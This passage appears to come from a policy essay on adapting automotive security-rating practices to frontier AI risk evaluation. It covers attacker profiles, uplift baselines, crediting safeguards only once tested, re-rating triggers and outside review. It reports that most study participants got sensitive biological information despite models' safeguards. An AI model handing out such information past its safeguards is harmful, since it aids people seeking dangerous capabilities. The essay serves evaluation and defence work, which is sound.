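The point values transfer poorly, but several practices from vehicle security do not depend on them. One is stating the assumed attacker before rating anything. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* defines five attacker profiles, from an owner with unlimited access to a remote intruder who can only run software. For biology, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had completed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises companies, in its guidance on threat scenarios, to specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact.

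The best objection to rating a capability for one precise attacker profile is that the rating can miss attackers who don't fit it. A model may help a student only a little but greatly help a trained biologist or someone unusually good at using AI. Developers can rate several profiles, but controlled studies are expensive, and each additional profile needs its own participants. A developer that can afford only one study should at least name the attackers it left out.

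Rating the same attack with and without the system is just as important, because a model's test score does not show how much more it helps an attacker than a search engine would. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends identifying the bottleneck that a model removes, the resulting change in speed or expertise, and the human and physical obstacles that remain. A developer could put those answers next to each factor score to show readers what had changed.

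However, it is getting harder to find people who work without AI. Zhang and colleagues had to steer participants away from the AI summaries in Google's search results, and four people in the laboratory trial's internet group reported occasional use of AI. The baseline also changes as other models improve. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a narrowing gap on cyber tasks between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. A fixed baseline date, such as OpenAI's 2021, prevents the baseline from changing, but researchers cannot give participants the internet as it was that year, so they have to estimate part of the comparison.

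An AI developer could apply the no-credit rule for vehicle hardware to a model's safeguards, rating the model as if it had none until tests show how well they work. Caution is reasonable because 89.6% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

A strict version of the rule would give a carefully monitored model the same rating as one that anyone can download and modify. It could also discourage developers from adding partial safeguards they cannot yet test. Publishing two ratings, one that ignores safeguards and one that counts only the tested ones, would reduce both problems. Even a good test result will lose value as attackers learn, so the developer should also say when it tested the safeguards.

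Breier and Hou reopen a decision when the design or the assumed attackers change, when the team adds a secret key or security decision to its list, or when someone publishes an attack on a similar component. For an AI model, reasons to rate again could include new tools, wider access, a published way around its safeguards, or a jump in test scores.

AI may change too fast for this to work as it does for cars. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, performance in some areas doubles every eight months, and models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. At that rate of doubling, performance would increase about 23-fold over the three years that a carmaker's management-system certificate can last. OpenAI changed its view of Astra after a few days of new results. Triggers based on published attacks would come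 too late for changes this fast, so developers also need to test during training.

The last practice is to let an outsider check the reasons. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they knew which group was which, and their assessors judged each task without knowing whether the participant had used AI. Those precautions make it harder to adjust the method to suit the result. Abbott's ratings of its heart devices suggest that a company rating its own model has a stronger incentive than these researchers to make such adjustments.

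Publishing the reasons for a high rating may help an attacker, because a convincing account of how a model shortened a dangerous task could describe the task in enough detail for someone to repeat it. Developers can show the full account to a few vetted reviewers and publish a summary, but everyone else then has to trust reviewers whom the developer may have chosen and paid. A government institute could choose the reviewers instead, provided the developer gave them the model and enough time to repeat the most important tests.
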